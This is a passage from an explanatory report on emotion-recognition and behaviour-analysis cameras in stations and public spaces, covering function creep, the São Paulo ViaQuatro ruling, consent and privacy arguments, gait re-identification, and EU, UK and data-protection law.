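Tiandy presents the camera partly as a safeguard for detainees. It can warn of a medical emergency, and the technology can also flag an officer who leaves a detainee unattended or questions a suspect alone. But a heart rate shown in red beside a suspect's face could also lead an interrogator to treat them as guilty, when fear, illness or climbing stairs could have caused the reading. Police could move from monitoring health to judging suspicion without changing the equipment, because both uses would rely on the same measurement. Zhang describes demonstrations to buyers from China and abroad, which show that the products are on the market but not how police use them.

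### Cameras with functions still switched off

British councils have begun to buy cameras with far more functions than they use. Liberty Investigates found in August 2026 that North Tyneside had live facial recognition on 193 cameras and Preston had it on 130. Neither council had consulted the public first.

There is no evidence that either council has switched on the detection of "aggressive behaviour" that sellers advertise for such cameras. Preston says it uses its technology to help deter and detect crime, anti-social behaviour, "violence, and aggression", but a camera can help with that by recording a fight for an investigator to watch later. Many of North Tyneside's cameras are in council housing blocks, and the council's stated uses include searching for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". That phrase could cover an officer's own judgement or an automatic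 alert about somebody loitering.

Facial recognition itself is in use, though unevenly. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. A watchlist is a set of pictures of people the system should find. Preston said it had a watchlist on just one indoor camera, for people banned from the town hall. It later confirmed that this camera is in the centre where residents go for help with welfare and benefits.

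Dallas police have made a similar purchase. *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* (Wood, 2026) reports that a representative said the new AI cameras include facial recognition but the department did not plan to use it. Even if that statement is sincere, a new police chief could reverse the decision without buying or installing anything.

### The routes that new purposes take

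The table separates new uses that somebody put into practice from those that remained possible or proposed.

| Case | What the software measured | First purpose | Further purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willesden Green | Actions and positions | Safety, and statistics on fares | Finding repeat fare evaders | Actual: TfL changed the system, but built no cases |
| Reading station | People with bicycles | Safety trial | Police search for thieves | Actual: police used it in investigations |
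| Network Rail's ticket barriers | Faces | Passenger statistics | Satisfaction and advertising | Capacity: suggested, with no sign of use |
| British councils | Faces | Crime and anti-social behaviour | Alerts about aggression | Capacity: available on such cameras |
| Dallas | Crowds, among other things | Policing | Facial recognition | Capacity: police say they won't use it |

The spread from safety to commercial uses has the least evidence behind it, but there is an incentive for it. In *How AI-enabled cameras are becoming operational sensors*, Barbosa tells the security industry that the biggest return on an AI camera might have nothing to do with security. Shops and event organisers already buy emotion analysis. Scientific American reports that Zenus told Hilton Hotels that an event with puppies and ice cream was more engaging than the open bar. That analysis was for marketing from the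 start, so it isn't function creep, but using a station's safety cameras for marketing would be. Network Rail's trial shows that this would be a short step, because its cameras were already sending images of faces to Amazon.

Adding functions to existing cameras is well documented. At Willesden Green, TfL ran all its new analysis on analogue cameras that were about 20 years old, without moving them. Reading station asked for a count of the suitcases, pushchairs and bicycles that people took on an escalator, which was outside the original contract, and the developers retrained a camera to provide it. Most people would probably welcome the count, since 75% to 80% of the station's accidents happened on escalators. Cisco's *Digitalization of National Rail Infrastructure* advertises the ability to add functions as a reason to buy the cameras.

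Suppliers' pricing may encourage this kind of growth. Cisco proposed a "Foundation" licence for each camera that counted people or detected trespass, and an additional "Advanced" licence for luggage detection or demographics. A manager could then add face analysis to a camera by paying for another licence, with no new installation for passengers to notice. Public rules may also date from when cameras did little but record. Liang (2026), in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy*, reports that AI analysis and live facial recognition have outgrown Scotland's 2011 CCTV framework.

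Software can also search stored footage. Reading had the highest level of bicycle theft of any station in the UK, and the British Transport Police asked for help. The software couldn't recognise a theft, but it could find every moment when a person appeared with a bicycle, so an officer no longer had to watch hours of recordings. After the cameras were installed in November 2022, thefts fell by 72% on the previous year and courts convicted 13 people. The 72% is marked as still to be confirmed on the station's feedback form. The form also lists the cameras' picture quality as a reason for the success, so the software's contribution is unclear.

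Police could search for emotions in the same way, by running new software over old recordings and listing everyone who scored highly for anger. Nothing suggests that Network Rail or TfL has done this. How far back police could search depends on how long the operator keeps its footage. TfL's system normally kept images for 14 days. Network Rail's *Surveillance privacy notice* sets six years for footage disclosed to the police, other third parties or its own safety investigators, so police could search such footage from 2026 with software released in 2032.

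Trials can also turn into lasting programmes. Cisco's UK blog describes a follow-up, the Advanced Smart Analytic Programme, in which Network Rail is applying the technology it tested to unstaffed stations, remote storage sites and busy stations such as Manchester Piccadilly. At Leeds, the system could take in up to 350 cameras, according to Travel Tomorrow, compared with five to seven at each station in the first trial. The technology is being used on a larger scale, but nothing in Cisco's description suggests that the programme includes emotion analysis.

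TfL moved on to a narrower use of AI. *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) describes a trial at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, in which software looks for people and objects on the rails and alerts the control centre. TfL was also looking for other places to run similar trials. Separately, Liberty Investigates reports that the British Transport Police used live facial recognition on the Underground in August 2026, at Victoria station, as part of a pilot. Because this is a different organisation using a different system, it doesn't break TfL's promise that the Willesden Green software would not recognise faces, though passengers may find the distinction hard to see.

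Operators sometimes remove functions too, usually because they annoy staff. TfL switched off its litter alerts, although they were very accurate, because the station already had cleaners and the supervisors were tired of alerts about newspapers. Night staff asked TfL to turn off everything except alerts for people on the track. At Reading, fare evaders and others had been climbing a wall beside Platform 1, and the trespass alerts helped to justify building a barrier there. The station proposed removing the alerts about 12 weeks after the barrier was complete, because they would no longer be needed.

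## Can people in a public place consent, and what privacy do they lose?

When Transport for London decided to unblur the faces of suspected fare evaders at Willesden Green, it involved its privacy staff and two steering groups but not the passengers. One defence of such systems is that people consent to them by walking in. Lawyers and philosophers usually require consent to be informed, specific, freely given and revocable. This means that a person must know what she is agreeing to, agree to that particular use, be able to refuse without serious disadvantage, and be able to change her mind later.

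### The doors on Line 4

A court in São Paulo has ruled on a system whose operator never asked for consent. In 2018, ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the city's metro, put advertising screens with cameras on platform doors at seven stations. While passengers watched the adverts, software estimated their gender, age group and emotion from their faces. The case concerned around 350,000 passers-by, according to *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*, a statement by the digital rights group Access Now. In an expert opinion for the court, Access Now noted that the analytics company AdMobilize made the system.

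ViaQuatro described the doors in different ways. The consumer prosecutor Eduardo Ulian, in an opinion for the Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo (2018), quoted a company email describing a sensor that analysed the shapes of the face and body and reported anger, joy or neutrality. A May 2018 press release mentioned four emotions and said that the software used people's height to judge whether they were children, young people or adults. The company's president had called the doors a marketing tool that might increase sales. Ulian found no sign that ViaQuatro had told passengers about the analysis or asked their permission. He also argued that the camera's position disguised it, because people looking at the advert would not notice they were being filmed.

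Idec, a Brazilian consumer protection institute, sued ViaQuatro. The court ordered the company to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day, and later to cover them with stickers. ViaQuatro then asked to keep showing adverts on the same screens, which it could do without reading passengers' faces, and the court replied that its order had never forbidden the adverts.

ViaQuatro's main defence was that the doors detected faces but did not recognise them. It said that it stored no images and produced only statistics, which could not identify anybody. In its filing, it said the doors measured emotions, along with the number of people, their gender and age group, and how long they paid attention.

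### What the judges decided

Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled against ViaQuatro on 7 May 2021. In her first-instance judgment, on file at the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), she held that the company, as the operator of a public service, had to prove its claims about storage and identification. ViaQuatro had never asked for an expert to examine the installed doors. It offered a report from another lawsuit, which three individuals had brought and lost. The expert in that case had examined identical equipment, not the doors themselves. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec had taken no part in the examination.

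The judge also held that ViaQuatro would have lost even if its claims were true, because it had captured people's images for commercial gain without their knowledge or consent. In her view, merely detecting a face "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data", which Brazilian law protects as sensitive. She ordered ViaQuatro to stop, and to give passengers clear and specific information and get their consent before starting again.

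She called the doors very different from security cameras, which she considered acceptable and even necessary for passengers' safety. She was not asked whether a security camera may also infer emotions, so an operator that used the same software to look for aggression could argue that the ruling does not apply.

Idec had asked for at least R$100 million in collective damages. The judge awarded R$100,000, about US$19,000 at the time, partly because nobody had proved that ViaQuatro had shared the images or stored them permanently. She also worried that a large award might worsen the service or raise fares, so that passengers would pay for their own compensation. Both sides appealed, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *IDEC vs. Via Quatro* (2022), a case summary from Columbia University.

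On 10 May 2023, the appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000 (Idec, 2023). That is about R$1.43 for each of the 350,000 people, although the money goes to a public fund, not to the passengers. ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point, and no later ruling seems to be public.

### Four conditions on a concourse

ViaQuatro told passengers nothing, so it failed at the first condition. An operator that tried harder would still struggle with all four.

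For consent to be **informed**, a notice would have to explain which emotions the software infers, who receives the result, what staff do with it and how often it is wrong. A 100-word notice takes 30 seconds to read at 200 words a minute, but the woman in earlier sections crosses the concourse in 16 seconds. A harder problem is that the operator may not know the error rate either. Network Rail's supplier could not check the accuracy of its face analysis, so there was no measured error rate to give passengers.

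Consent must be specific, so a person who agrees to a camera that looks for people on the tracks has not agreed to one that scores moods. If the operator runs a vision-language model, a manager can change what the system looks for by typing a new instruction, which the earlier consent does not cover.

A commuter who objects to emotion recognition can stop using the station. If the next best route takes 20 minutes longer each way, avoiding the station adds about 147 hours of travel over 220 working days. Some people have no other route. Under those conditions, her continued use of the station shows only that she needs to get to work, not that she has freely consented.

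Consent to emotion recognition in a public place is hard to revoke. Suppose a passer-by changes her mind and asks the operator to delete her scores. The operator can find them only if it has kept data that identifies her. To leave her out in future, the software would have to recognise her on every visit, which means keeping a record of her face or her walk.

People can give real consent to some uses. For example, volunteers could sign up for a field test, read a full explanation at home, and walk through a marked lane that no one else uses. A security system can't depend on volunteers, because anyone planning an attack would decline. Police and transport operators therefore usually rely on legal grounds other than consent, which the next section covers.

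### Signs, side gates and votes

Signs can be useful even if they don't produce consent. São Paulo's public defenders, who joined Idec's case, argued that passengers who were not told about the doors could not protest against them. EU law requires deployers to notify people in many cases. A sign lets people complain to the operator, ask a regulator to investigate, or take another route if they have one. But a sign at the only entrance informs people of a decision the operator has already made.

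**An opt-out route** gives passengers a choice if it is easy to use. A gate without emotion analysis that adds two minutes to each trip would add nearly 15 hours a year to a twice-daily commuter's travel. If only one passenger in 100 uses the gate, staff may suspect those who do of hiding something and watch them more closely than the software would have. The operator could avoid most of these problems by analysing only passengers who choose to enter a marked lane.

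Treating entry as consent is reasonable where people know the terms and can easily go elsewhere. Someone who buys a ticket stating that the show films its audience has little reason to object. The approach fits a station poorly because people need to use the station, and because the operator could treat the single act of entering as agreement to anything it later adds.

Approval by elected bodies replaces individual choice with a collective one. Legislators can set limits that no passenger could negotiate alone, such as an end date, a list of permitted functions and an independent evaluation like the one French law required for the Olympic trials. An official's permission is a much weaker substitute for individual choice. ViaQuatro argued that the metro authority had authorised its advertising activity. The prosecutors answered that this was irrelevant because the state can't give away citizens'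 fundamental rights, and the judge adopted their argument.

A citizens' panel can give an informed view from ordinary people on one narrow question, which elections seldom do. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened 50 members of the public as a Citizens' Biometrics Council. After hearing from experts, the members asked for stronger regulation and independent oversight of biometric technologies. Such panels only advise, so a government or local council can ignore them. They may also leave out the people most affected by errors. If one passenger in 500 uses a wheelchair, a panel of 50 drawn at random has only about a 10% chance of including a wheelchair user. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but a majority could still vote for a system whose false alarms fall mainly on a minority.

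### Being seen and being analysed

A system can operate without people's consent and still do little harm, so the case against emotion recognition also depends on what people lose. That loss is hard to identify because a passenger on a concourse is already in full view.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered an influential answer in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her account, each setting has norms about what information people reveal there and where it may go next, and a breach of privacy is a breach of those norms. A patient who describes an illness to her doctor has not made it available to her employer. Applied to a station, the argument has four steps:

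1. A passenger lets the people around her see how she looks and walks, because she could not travel otherwise.
2. The norms of the setting cover that kind of seeing. Other passengers glance at her, staff keep an eye out for trouble, and everyone moves on.
3. Software that scores her mood creates a new kind of information and sends it to people who would not otherwise have it, such as an advertiser.
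4. This breaks the norms of the setting, so whoever wants the information has to justify taking it.

Critics can attack the second step because norms change. Most passengers who once would have found CCTV strange now take it for granted. If emotion recognition became common, people might come to expect it, and on a simple reading the breach would disappear. Nissenbaum anticipated this objection. A new practice can be better than the old norm, but its supporters have to show that it serves the values and purposes of the setting, not just that it is common. A camera that detects falls passes this test easily because it helps passengers travel safely. ViaQuatro's doors fail because, as the prosecutors pointed out, the data did nothing to improve the transport service. Software meant to detect distress on a platform is harder to judge. Its purpose is good, so the answer depends largely on whether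 it works and who responds.

### When nobody knows her name

One argument against ViaQuatro's defence, that it identified nobody, is that inferring people's feelings can intrude on their privacy even if they stay anonymous. People have some control over who learns what they feel. A woman who has just had bad news, for example, can keep her face still until she gets home. Software that infers feelings from small signs is meant to get around that control. If it succeeds, she loses the control when the software makes the inference. Anonymity would then limit what others can do with the result, but it would not remove the intrusion.

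The argument is strongest when the system acts on one person. A guard who approaches a woman because a screen has marked her "distressed" knows something she was trying to hide, even without knowing her name. The argument is weaker for statistics, because if the software adds her to a total and immediately discards her other data, nobody learns anything about her in particular. She can still complain that she was used. Idec's lawyer Lucas Sammachi Fracca called the doors "a kind of forced market research", and the prosecutors thought the most serious abuse was that the survey was mandatory. A company can normally ask people how they react to an advert and pay them for answering, and they can refuse.

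If the software is as unreliable as earlier sections suggest, it rarely reveals what anyone feels, but it can still harm people because staff may treat its guesses as knowledge. A passenger wrongly marked "angry" can face the same questions, search or entry on file as one who is really angry. She may also find the label harder to challenge than most errors. A person accused of jumping a barrier can point to the recording, but a recording can't prove that someone felt calm. A more accurate system would misjudge fewer people but expose the feelings of more.

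### "Anyone could have seen it"

Defenders of these systems can argue that posture is public. If a guard sees a slumped passenger who seems sad and asks whether he is all right, most people would call that kind. On this view, software monitoring the same concourse detects nothing the guard could not have noticed, and passengers may find it less unpleasant than an officer who stares or gossips. Defenders can therefore conclude that if people are allowed to look, they should also be allowed to use a machine to do it.

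Critics usually argue that emotion recognition differs from being watched by a guard in scale, permanence and automation. A guard who gave each passenger three seconds could assess 1,200 an hour, but a station with 100,000 passengers over a 20-hour day averages 5,000 an hour, and the software could score all of them on every camera they pass. The scores can also be stored. A guard forgets nearly everyone by the evening, while a commuter who crosses the concourse twice on each of 220 working days could leave 440 mood scores a year. Automation also makes the judgment harder to notice and question. A passenger who sees a guard watching her can ask him why, but she can't tell when a camera has scored her, and the person who receives the alarm may never have seen what caused it.

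This reply to the "anyone could see it" defence is strong against a database of scores linked over months. It is weak against a camera that detects falls, alerts the nearest member of staff and stores nothing, because that camera differs from a watching guard only in scale. An operator who relies on the defence should therefore be willing to give up stored scores, which no passer-by could have kept.

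### Does a skeleton protect privacy?

Some researchers, including Lu and colleagues, offer the technical answer of discarding the picture and keeping only the movement. Andreoletti and colleagues argued for this in more detail for their smart-city system. They argued that faces carry very sensitive information and that privacy is a general concern in a city. They therefore chose movement, although it is a less effective guide to emotion, and described this as a decision to "sacrifice effectiveness in the name of privacy".

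The claim has substance. A cropped colour picture of the woman on the concourse, 163 pixels high and about 60 wide, contains around 29,000 numbers, while a two-dimensional skeleton with 17 joints contains 34. The skeleton shows no face, skin colour or clothing, so a member of staff who looks at it would be unlikely to recognise her, and anyone who steals the files gets no photographs. Andreoletti and colleagues recorded even less, only the head and two hands, which leaves out the legs and gives 21 numbers per frame.

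However, part of their argument is that movement reveals less than a face does, and that advantage shrinks as the software improves. A system that read emotions as accurately from the body as from the face would not keep anyone's feelings private, however it handled the images.

The camera also has to film the woman before software can extract her skeleton, so the protection depends on the operator discarding the video. An operator can later change a rule about discarding video, as Transport for London changed its rule about blurring.

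A moving skeleton can be enough to identify someone. In *Recognizing Friends by Their Walk* (1977), the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski reduced six walkers to points of light on their joints. People who knew the walkers named the right one 38% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. Software does better. *GaitGraph* (Teepe et al., 2021) estimated skeletons from ordinary indoor video and matched each walk to earlier recordings of 50 people who were not in its training data. The best match was the right person about 88% of the time for normal walking, 75% when people carried a bag and 66% when they wore a coat, compared with 2% by guessing.

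Picking one person out of 50 in a laboratory is much easier than picking one out of a city. If software wrongly matches a given walk with one stranger in 1,000, a search among a day's 100,000 passengers would return about 100 wrong people along with the right one. But the operator often has other information about the person. If it also knows that the person passes within the same ten minutes each morning, only about 830 passengers remain, and the search would return about one wrong person. A travel card tapped at the barrier as the person walks past could then supply their name.

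The risk exists even if the emotion system does none of this, because somebody else could run the matching later on the stored skeletons. The São Paulo judge cited a 2019 Brazilian decree that lists gait as a biometric feature, alongside fingerprints and the shape of the face. Storing skeletons for months on the grounds that they are anonymous creates this risk, and a system can avoid most of it by discarding each skeleton within seconds and keeping only an alarm.

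Anonymity also conflicts with accuracy. Personal baselines work only if the system recognises people on every visit, so an operator can't promise both baselines and anonymity.

### What the public thinks, and how people behave when watched

Most surveys about biometrics cover facial recognition, which people may judge differently from emotion recognition because it identifies them. *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* (McStay, 2020) reports a survey of 2,068 people in the UK about technologies that capture emotion, including adverts in public places. About half were not comfortable with these technologies in any form. Roughly three in ten accepted them if the data did not identify anyone, and fewer than one in ten accepted them if it did.

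Anonymity therefore makes a difference to a substantial minority, which gives ViaQuatro's defence some support, but about half of respondents objected regardless. The survey dates from 2015 and mostly concerned media and advertising. People might be more willing to accept a system that looks for passengers at risk of suicide, or less willing to accept one that alerts the police. A short survey question also can't convey how often the software is wrong.

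Evidence that people act differently when watched comes mostly from other kinds of surveillance. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), a review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues of 40 years of studies, found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras evidently deter some thieves but few people in a fight. Ordinary CCTV already provides this reduction in crime, and nothing in the review suggests that adding emotion analysis would increase it.

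Surveillance can also discourage lawful behaviour, which is known as a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, which were legal to read, dropped after the June 2013 revelations about online surveillance by the US government. The study concerned the internet, so it offers only an analogy for a station, where people might avoid a protest or an argument on the phone.

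Nobody seems to have measured whether passengers behave differently when they know that software is judging their emotions. The São Paulo case provides no evidence, because the passengers didn't know. If an operator puts up signs disclosing the software, some people will probably try to look calm. The software is then more likely to miss an angry passenger who slows down and relaxes his arms, while a nervous passenger who stiffens in front of the camera may set off an alarm that she wouldn't have set off without the signs.

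## What does the law allow?

ViaQuatro lost its case in São Paulo because it had filmed passengers for commercial gain without telling them. A company that installed the same doors on a European platform today, with a clear sign beside them, might not break any of the European Union's specific rules on emotion recognition. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers emotions at work and in education, but allows it in stations, shops and streets under certain conditions, most of which do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the limits come mainly from older laws on data protection, human rights and police powers, as they do in Britain and the United States.

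### Where the EU draws the line

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives eleven examples of emotions, including anger, shame and amusement. Fear is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions because they are physical states. Detecting an obvious expression, gesture or movement, such as a frown or a moving arm, doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion.

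The table applies these rules to alerts that a concourse camera might send.

| Alert | Emotion recognition system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Arm raised" | No | An obvious movement |
| "Person on the floor" | No | A position, or at most a physical state |
| "Tired" | No | Recital 18 excludes fatigue |
| "Angry, 0.71" | Yes | An emotion inferred from the body |
| "About to attack" | Yes | An intention |
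| "Possible aggression", set off by a raised arm | Unclear | Depends on what the system is for |

The last row is the raised-arm rule from Willesden Green, which an EU station could easily copy. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its maker gives it, including in sales material. If the maker's brochure promises to spot passengers "before they turn violent", the system is one for inferring intentions, even if the software only compares wrist height with shoulder height. A maker who sells the same software as a gesture detector has a good argument that the definition doesn't cover it.

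Pacing near a suicide hotspot is just as hard to classify. The software reports only a movement, but the police install it to find people who intend to kill themselves. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, includes suicidal intentions among those the Act might cover and notes that the Act does not define "intention".

General vision-language models have no single purpose, so the EU AI Act regulates them according to how the customer uses them. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives such a model a high-risk purpose becomes its "provider" and takes on the maker's legal duties. Once those duties begin, a railway company could become the provider of an emotion recognition system because a security manager typed "alert me if someone looks angry".

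### Banned at work, allowed on the concourse

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly with the scientific objections that Barrett and colleagues raised to inferring emotions from faces, and partly with the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor.

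The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment and any physical or virtual place where people work. It interprets the exceptions narrowly. The safety exception covers protecting life or health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud, and the medical exception doesn't cover monitoring staff for stress or burnout.

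The ban does not cover customers. The Commission accepts that a business may use cameras to detect suspicious customers, provided that it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. Avoiding tracking employees is hard on a concourse, where the same cameras film guards, cleaners and ticket staff. With the overlapping two-second windows that Andreoletti and colleagues used, the software would assess a guard about 28,800 times in an eight-hour shift. The operator would have to make the software ignore staff, perhaps by recognising uniforms, but the software would still assess any contractor in ordinary clothes.

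Some systems that monitor crowds may also fall outside the rules. The definition refers to the emotions of individuals, and the Commission excludes crowd-control systems that don't rely on biometric data, such as a microphone that measures how loud a stadium stand is. But software that gives each of 500 people an anger score and reports only the average probably counts as emotion recognition, because it infers each person's emotion even if no operator sees the individual scores.

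The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, although the definition of an emotion recognition system covers both. An employer might therefore argue that it is allowed to predict which workers are about to steal, as long as it doesn't assess their moods. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too. One of the Commission's examples, software that infers that a student is "furious and about to become violent", combines an emotion with an intention. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unresolved whether the ban covers intentions and whether it covers systems that infer emotions only as a side function.

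### The rules for public places, and when they start

Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition outside work and education as a high-risk use. The maker of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, use suitable training data, build in logging and human oversight, and state its accuracy in the instructions. Where no official European technical standard exists, an outside body will have to assess the system before it goes on sale. A station operator will have to keep the logs for at least six months, put trained staff in charge of oversight, and assess the effect on passengers' fundamental rights before switching the system on.

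The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A maker could declare the 90% that one network scored on the E-Gait dataset, and an assessor would need to know the research well to see that this is weak evidence of how accurate the system would be with a ceiling camera. Still, buyers could question the declared figure.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless the maker significantly changes the design, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. Operators who want to avoid the duties therefore have a reason to buy before December 2027.

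Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. The sign has to be at the entrance, because passengers would see a notice on the platform only after the camera had assessed them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, define the scope of the Article 50 duties. A company that breaches those duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the workplace ban, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

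The duty to inform does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, as long as there are appropriate safeguards. An advertiser who reads a passenger's mood has to tell her, but the police may not have to, even though she has more to lose from their false alarms, which could lead to a search. The police have a reason for secrecy, because a notice would warn an attacker to hide signs of tension, such as stiff arms. The exception applies only if a law permits the use, so the police can't rely on it just because they think a system would be helpful.

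### Is a skeleton biometric data?

The AI Act works alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the two define biometric data differently. Both require it to be personal data that technical processing has produced from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but only the GDPR also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

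Suppose software extracts a woman's skeleton from video, labels her "angry" and deletes everything except the alarm within seconds. Under the AI Act, the skeleton is biometric data and the software is an emotion recognition system. Under the GDPR, the skeleton is probably ordinary personal data, because nobody uses it to identify her. Article 9, which contains the GDPR's strictest rules, covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. It would not stop the operator from scoring her mood, but it might apply if the software inferred something about her health, such as depression.

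Storing the skeletons weakens the operator's legal position, because *GaitGraph* showed that skeletons of a person walking may well be enough to identify them, even if the operator never tries. Using personal baselines falls directly under Article 9's restrictions, because the system has to recognise each person on every visit.

The difference between the definitions may also create a loophole in the AI Act. Under Recital 14, biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR. If a court took that to mean that the data must be able to identify someone, the Act would not cover systems that label emotions but cannot identify anybody, and the workplace ban would be much weaker. The Commission prefers the Act's own wider definition, but its guidelines do not bind the courts. Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Commission has disregarded Recital 14 and wants the matter clarified. The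 Commission's reading seems better, since Parliament and the member states could have copied the GDPR's condition into the Act and did not.

### Legal grounds other than consent

Since real consent is hard to get on a concourse, operators look to other grounds in the GDPR. A private company will usually claim a "legitimate interest". It has to show that the interest is genuine, that the processing is necessary for it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. A public body normally needs a task assigned to it by law. Police forces come under a separate directive, which also requires a basis in law.

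An advertiser has a genuine interest in knowing whether people like an advert, but it hardly needs to scan every passenger when it could pay a few hundred volunteers to watch the advert and answer questions. A railway company looking for passengers in distress has a stronger interest, but it would still have to explain why it needs to infer their feelings when software can detect falls, pacing or people on the tracks more reliably, and reviewers can check those detections.

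The Hungarian data protection authority considered the legitimate-interest argument in 2022. Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse the voices of people on its customer service calls, partly to estimate their emotions. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. It also said that the bank needed a separate assessment for its employees, who are in a weaker position. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority did so without classifying the voice data as biometric. Ordinary data protection rules may therefore be enough to stop an emotion recognition system, though this case concerned recorded calls that the bank could link to its customers.

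People can normally object when an organisation processes their data on the basis of a legitimate interest. That right is hard to exercise on a concourse, because the system can't exclude a person without recognising them. France's data protection authority took a similar view of AI cameras in 2022 and concluded that many uses would need a specific law.

The French parliament passed a law for the Olympic surveillance trials. It allowed software to flag listed events but banned biometric data processing and facial recognition. Legislators can therefore authorise behaviour detection without authorising emotion recognition. But the trials needed a special law, an end date and an evaluation committee, which most operators do not have.

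### What the United Kingdom has decided so far

Britain has left the EU, so the AI Act does not govern cameras in British stations. British data protection law keeps the GDPR's narrower definition of biometric data, which covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned organisations against using "emotion analysis" technologies, but did not ban them. It said it had yet to see any that met the requirements of data protection law, and doubted that the technology worked.

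Police forces have no specific law to rely on, so they use their general common law powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. In its consultation, the Home Office estimated that a Croydon resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own policies to understand why live facial recognition is on her high street.

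That legal basis is shaky even for facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. An emotion recognition system flags anyone who resembles its examples of anger, rather than people on a watchlist, and whoever sets the alarm threshold determines how many people it flags. A court that objected to an open-ended watchlist would probably object to this too.

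The consultation, which ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, asked whether a new law should cover inferential technology. Its examples included the alerts about pacing and collapse, and judging truthfulness in a polygraph test. The Home Office also listed factors for judging how far a technology intrudes on privacy, including how many people it affects and whether it locates, identifies or draws inferences about them. The survey published with the consultation asked about facial recognition, not emotion recognition. Of the 3,920 respondents, 88% accepted live facial recognition for terrorism and 56% accepted it for antisocial behaviour. Alerts about aggression on a concourse would mostly concern incidents closer to antisocial behaviour than to terrorism.

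In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supported responsible police use of biometric technologies but insisted that data protection law must stay central. Privacy International (2026) warned in its response that people who know they are being watched may avoid protests or certain groups, which would affect their rights to free expression and assembly as well as privacy. PROBabLE Futures, a research project led from Northumbria University, proposed sorting uses into low, medium and high risk in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026). High-risk uses would need an independent regulator's permission in advance and technology that was already certified.

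The government published its response on 4 November 2026. The Home Office intends to legislate for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" and to create an independent body that monitors compliance and enforces standards. The consultation had proposed covering only law enforcement, but the planned framework also covers other public bodies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would apply in England and Wales to biometric systems that public bodies use for law enforcement or certain safeguarding purposes, and would become law through the Police Reform Bill.

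The government's announcement doesn't settle whether emotion recognition is a "similar technology". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the new watchdog will oversee "current and future technologies" and that every technology the police use will be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. If a force persistently breaks the rules, a court could order it to stop using the technology. The announcement does not mention emotion or behaviour detection. The one specific new rule it describes, that officers must believe wanted people could be in the area, makes sense only for a system that looks for known individuals.

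Some of the general requirements would be hard to meet if they applied. EconoTimes reports that, under the government's plan, systems should be based on sound science, properly evaluated and continually reviewed. A fall detector could probably meet that standard after a well-designed trial, but a system that labels strangers angry would have no field test to support it and, if it is body-based, no published error rates by race.

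William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), but he says nothing specific about emotions either. He asks what tests of necessity and proportionality the law will contain, and who will decide whether a given application works and is acceptable, which is the main question for emotion recognition. He considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies later, because he expects video analysis to radically change what ordinary surveillance cameras can do.

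Private operators will get their own code, but its scope looks limited. The Home Office describes it as a code for businesses, such as shops, that use facial recognition to tackle crime. A shopping centre that measured its customers' moods to improve its window displays would not be tackling crime, so the code would not apply and the ICO would remain the main regulator. Webster asks how anyone will enforce the code. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, argued for holding police and private users of live facial recognition in public spaces to consistent standards. The argument applies at least as well to emotion recognition, since a passenger can't tell by looking at a camera whether it belongs to the police, the railway or an advertiser.

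The details depend on the bill. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a separate parliamentary investigation on 25 November into how police forces use new technologies and whether those technologies deliver the promised benefits.

### The United States and China

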